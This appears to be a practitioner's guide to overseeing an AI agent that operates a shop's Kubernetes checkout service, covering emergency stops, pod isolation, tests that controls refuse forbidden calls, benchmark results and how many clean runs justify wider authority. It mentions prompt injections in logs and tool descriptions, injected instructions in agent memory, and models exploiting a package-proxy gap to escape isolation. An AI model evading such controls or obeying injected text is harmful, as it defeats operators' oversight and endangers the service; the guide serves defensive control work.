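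Cutting a pod's network access on Kubernetes takes some preparation, because standard network policies can only allow traffic. A new policy that allows nothing does not override an older one that allows something. The script can change the pod's labels so that only a policy that allows nothing applies to it. If a deployment manages the pod, changing the labels also detaches the pod from it, and Kubernetes starts a replacement. The script should then scale the deployment to zero, which leaves the isolated pod in place for the investigation. If GitOps manages the agent's deployment, the script has to first suspend the GitOps controller for that deployment, or the controller will start the agent again.

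The agent may be in the middle of a change when it is stopped. The deployment system should keep running to finish any rollback under way, because stopping it too could leave checkout running two versions. An engineer should use the trace to find other half-finished work.

Any on-call engineer should be able to run the stop command without approval, because an unnecessary stop only delays some work. The command needs its own credential that the agent can't access, and it has to work when the gateway is down. Before restarting the agent, the team should replace every credential it could have read and restore its memory to a point before the incident, since the current memory may still contain an injected instruction.

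## Testing the controls and widening the agent's authority

A stop command that nobody has run may fail when the shop needs it, and so may an admission policy that nobody has tried to break. Before the checkout agent changes anything in production, the team can work through seven steps in this order:

1. From inside the sandbox, try to reach forbidden hosts and find credentials.
2. Send calls that policy must refuse, and some that it must allow.
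3. Restore a backup.
4. Rehearse the stop procedure.
5. Let the agent diagnose past incidents from recorded data.
6. Let it watch live incidents without permission to change anything.
7. Allow one narrow, reversible action.

The first four steps test the controls. A script is better than the agent for these steps, because an agent that declines to delete checkout leaves the control untested. The last three steps test the agent, and they need many more trials because its behavior varies from run to run.

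### Sending calls that must fail

The isolation checks described earlier cover the first step. Jarmak also recommends listing every destructive action the running agent could take without a new human decision, including through helper services or permission to edit policies. The calls for the second step come from that list.

Jarmak tests each boundary in both directions. The agent's ordinary identity attempts a forbidden change, and the enforcing system has to refuse it. An identity with extra permission then has to succeed at its one intended action and fail at the destructive actions next to it. For the shop, the calls could be:

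| Call | Where the script sends it | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale checkout to zero | Gateway, as the agent | The gateway refuses |
| Scale checkout to zero | API server, as the tool server | The admission policy refuses |
| Read the card key | API server, as the tool server | RBAC refuses |
| Restart checkout without approval | Tool server | The tool server refuses |
| Restart checkout with a valid approval | Gateway, as the agent | Checkout restarts |
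| Restart checkout again with the same approval | Gateway, as the agent | The gateway refuses |

The tests include a restart that should succeed because a gateway that refused everything would pass all the other gateway tests. The second call skips the gateway because a refusal there would stop the call before it reached the admission policy, and a broken policy would go unnoticed. These tests should run on a test cluster with the production rules, since a control that fails its test lets the harmful action through.

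The approval gate needs a further test. Jarmak recommends removing each of the gate's components in turn, such as the approval service or a validation program, and confirming that the restart does not go ahead. Expired approvals and other routes to the same action also need testing.

Passing many such tests does not establish a failure rate for real attacks. *ZeroGate* (2026) reports that a system for checking agents' actions let through none of 1,360 inputs it should have refused, with a 95% interval for the error rate of zero to 0.282%. According to the paper, the interval describes repeated trials of one experiment, because the inputs were written for the test and resemble one another.

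Podala Narasimha's October 2026 architecture for Kubernetes, which combines many of these controls, has no measured results at all. By the paper's own analysis, at least two layers of defence cover each of its ten kinds of threat. Podala Narasimha lists four experiments that would test the design:

- a benchmark with prompt injections in logs, events, tickets and tool descriptions, run with no controls, with each layer alone and with all layers together
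- a bypass test that disables the layers above each control and checks whether that control alone prevents the harm
- measurements of the delay that the gateway and sandboxes add
- counts of how many approvals each incident requires, and how long they take

A team can do the second and fourth on its own systems without waiting for anyone to publish a benchmark.

### Rehearsing recovery and the stop command

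A backup job can report success for months while producing files that nobody can restore. An engineer who did not set up the backup should restore the latest one into an isolated environment, following only the written instructions. The engineer then starts checkout with the restored data, compares the number of orders with production, and notes how long the process took. Some material may have no backup. When Jarmak audited one of her own pipelines, all thirteen of its workflow components existed only as local files, with no earlier versions.

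The rehearsal should include a repair that stops halfway. Jarmak recommends killing the worker at five points: before it sends a request, after it sends it, after the change takes effect, after the confirmation arrives, and after the worker records the result. At the third point, the change exists but the worker has not received confirmation. The test also needs a deliberately naive worker that restarts from the beginning after a crash. This worker should duplicate the change, and if it does not, the test is probably faulty. Jarmak's own demonstration killed the worker at only one point, and all 13 checks passed.

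Podala Narasimha calls for a rehearsed stop procedure but does not describe the rehearsal. A useful rehearsal starts in staging while the script is sending harmless calls and a rollout is under way. The on-call engineer runs the stop command, and the team measures how long calls keep succeeding. The team then tries the agent's old token and checks that the rollout ends in a known state and that GitOps does not restart the agent. The team should then repeat the rehearsal with the gateway switched off, because the stop command must work without it.

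### Evidence grades for agents that run services

Once the controls pass, the team has to find out how well the agent works. Published evidence on this gets thinner as agents gain authority. In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues graded the strongest evaluation of each system they audited:

| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design without a test | That the design is conceivable |
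| E1 | A benchmark, often with injected faults | How systems compare, but not how they handle natural failures |
| E2 | Past production incidents | Performance on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A deployment or user study | That people use the system, but not that outcomes improved |
| E4 | A controlled trial in production | Whether recovery improved, and what harm the system did |

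Of the 22 systems, 14 only advise, six investigate with read-only access, and two, Nissist and STRATUS, have authority to write. Twelve systems have E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. Nissist carries out steps from troubleshooting guides and leaves unsupported steps to engineers. Its E3 grade comes from a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS has only E1 evidence, from benchmarks.

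Neither has controlled results from production. The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, an older system without a language-model agent. Narya predicts failures and chooses from a small set of preventive actions. Because the set was small, its developers were able to compare outcomes in production over fifteen months.

The audit also found no evaluation of a supervised operator, an agent that carries out a change after a person approves it. The shop plans to handle restarts this way, so it can't rely on evidence from the 22 systems and will have to collect its own. Companies may have better evidence than this, since the audit covers only published evaluations and ends in August 2026.

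### SREGym

Benchmarks are still useful for finding the kinds of incident that an agent handles badly. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, present 90 problems in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running. Each problem takes place on a live Kubernetes system:

1. The benchmark starts an application with simulated customers and injects one or more faults, such as a wrong network port or a damaged disk sector.
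2. The agent investigates the logs, metrics and traces, and submits a diagnosis.
3. The agent repairs the system with any kubectl commands it likes, and reports that it has finished.
4. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions. A program checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the grading model and a human expert agreed on 95. Some runs included unrelated disturbances, such as a pod that briefly restarts. The table shows averages over three runs of each problem.

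| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

These models date from early 2026 and have successors, so current agents probably score higher, but the differences between kinds of problem may last longer. Claude Code got both parts right in 60.8% of runs on problems from older benchmarks, but in only 28.2% on 13 problems with new types of failure. Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. The figures for the new types are rough because they come from only 39 runs per agent, three for each problem. Claude Code's score on them rose to 48.7% when disturbances were present, probably by chance, since disturbances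 are unlikely to have helped it.

One of the new problems is much like the checkout fault. A service waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer before retrying, up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of processor time sets off a storm of retries that continues after the shortage ends. On problems like this, agents reliably found the cause visible in the traces and settings, but none identified both interacting causes. At the shop, an agent might therefore fix the retries but miss whatever slowed the payment service.

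Agents also repaired systems they had misdiagnosed, succeeding in 22% to 62% of such cases, depending on the agent and conditions. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, while others tried fixes until one worked. In production, each failed attempt would have affected customers, so a team should score the diagnosis and the number of attempts as well as the final state.

#### How far injected faults resemble real ones

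SREGym is closer to real incidents than most earlier benchmarks. Many of those create faults with tools that kill pods or drop network packets, so the system itself has no defect to repair. In some, the agent could find the program that injected the fault and switch it off. SREGym puts an actual defect into the system and hides the program that injected it.

Zhao and colleagues point out that real incidents can develop gradually, involve several faults at once, or come from a policy change or an outside company. SREGym covers some simultaneous faults, but most of its applications are demonstrations and its customers are simulated. If the shop's bank had an outage, the agent would be unable to inspect the cause and should tell a person.

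SREGym's agents could also run any kubectl command, while the checkout agent has only a handful of operations, so the published scores don't show how an agent performs behind a gateway. SREGym is open source and doesn't prescribe how an agent is built, so a team could adapt some of its problems to run through its own tool servers.

### From past incidents to one live action

For the fifth step, the team gives the agent the telemetry and code from past incidents as they stood at the first alert. The team must use the repository version from before the fix and withhold the incident report, or the agent can read the answer. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the agent with simple rules and with the engineers' own timelines on cost, time, quality of evidence and final answer. The set should include incidents where the evidence fits several causes and the agent should hand over to a person.

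A collection of recorded incidents may lack a measurement that the agent requests because nobody took it, and it includes only incidents that someone noticed and documented.

In the sixth step, often called shadow mode, real alerts start the agent, but its tools are read-only. It records its diagnosis and the exact call it would make. The on-call engineers should not see this record until the incident is over, since it could influence what they do. The team then compares the record with what the engineers did. Shadow mode removes the benefit of hindsight, but it cannot show whether the agent's repair would have worked, because nobody carries it out.

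The first live action should be frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically, as Narya's actions were. Restarting checkout fits these criteria fairly well. It leaves the image, the settings and the stored orders unchanged, so there is little to undo, and the tool server can check whether the new copies accept orders. At first an engineer approves every restart. If the record is good, the gateway can later allow restarts without approval, within the hourly limit and only when no deployment is under way.

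The audit log already holds rejected and expired requests, but this record also has to show which proposals engineers corrected. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting it. The approval rate is 100%, even though the agent would get each query wrong on its own. A restart counts as a success only if checkout is healthy afterwards.

A practitioner's article that Jarmak cites suggests giving an agent more authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. No measurement supports that threshold. A percentage also means little without the number of cases, since nine approvals out of ten are much weaker evidence than 90 out of 100.

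### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a restart goes wrong with probability p each time, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is just under 1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the exact formula to the common habit of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean runs leave a failure rate of up to 25.9% possible, so they cannot rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. The 25.9% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not the probability that the next action will fail.

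The last column of this table uses the invented figure of two restarts a day at the shop.

| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 days |
| 5% | 59 | 30 days |
| 2% | 149 | 75 days |
| 1% | 299 | 150 days |
| 0.5% | 598 | 299 days |

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage networks, uses the same rule and calls for a few hundred runs in each condition where it claims damage below 1%. A single failure raises the number considerably. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 runs are needed with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. At 95% confidence, the same method requires 59, 93 and 124 runs.

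The bound applies only to the class of action that the team tested. Three hundred clean restarts of checkout are no evidence about rollbacks, or about restarts of the payment service. There are other limits as well:

- **Similar runs count for less.** A hundred restarts in one night, all with the same staging fault, are closer to one test than to a hundred.
- **The reviewer is part of the record.** If engineers caught the bad proposals, a clean record describes the agent and the engineers together. Taneja and Weber know of no way to separate the two from approvals alone. Shadow mode helps somewhat, because the agent's proposals there reach the record unfiltered.
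- **Small rates add up.** At a failure rate of 1%, the shop's 730 restarts a year would include about seven failures.
- **Test conditions may not match production.** *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies similar bounds for multi-step tasks, warns that they depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test.

Taneja and Weber's own system restarts its count after every rejection, so an agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually pass a test meant to exclude it. It will produce 59 clean runs in a row after 392 approvals on average. The team should instead fix the number of runs in advance and count every failure among them.

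Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which develops the system, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The system always requires approval for some actions, including deployments, destructive commands and access to credentials, however clean the record. This seems right, because even a 1% bound on the failure rate is too high when one failure can delete the orders. A failed restart wastes only a few minutes, so a bound of 5% may be acceptable there, and the shop can reach it in a month.

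### When to withdraw authority

A team can tell more easily when authority has lost its basis if it wrote that basis down. Zhao and colleagues propose six questions to answer before each increase:

- Which services and time ranges support each of the agent's claims?
- Which tools can it call?
- Which of those calls change something?
- How does it express uncertainty or decline to act?
- What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback?
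- Which level of testing supports the authority requested?

If a later change makes one of these answers wrong, the authority should lapse until someone has repeated the relevant tests. For the shop, the rules could be:

| Event | What the agent may still do | What restores its authority |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a major change to its instructions or tools | Read and propose | Past incidents, shadow mode and a new count of runs |
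| A change to a role, a policy or a tool server | Read and propose | The calls that must fail and the calls that must succeed |
| Missing telemetry or a new log format | Read and propose, with a warning to reviewers | Past incidents replayed with the new data |
| More rejections or rollbacks than the agreed limit | Restart only with approval | An explanation and a new count of runs |
| A forbidden call succeeds | Nothing, because the team runs the stop procedure | A repaired control and all seven steps |

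The count has to restart with each new model because, as Jarmak notes, a track record describes one combination of model, prompt and harness. The new model may fail on incidents that the old one handled, even if its average score is better. The team should record the exact model version and treat a provider's unannounced update as a change of model. The isolation tests also need repeating, because a more capable model may find a gap that its predecessor never used, as OpenAI's models did with a package proxy in July 2026.

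This makes very low failure rates hard to establish from production use. At two restarts a day, the shop would need 150 days to support a rate below 1%, and it may well have changed models by then. Clark and colleagues tested a version of GPT-5.4 from March 2026, and by October other researchers were testing GPT-6.1. Trials in staging can shorten the wait, but they are weaker evidence about production. For any action whose failure would be expensive, the shop should rely on the limits around the agent and keep the approval step, however good the agent's record.
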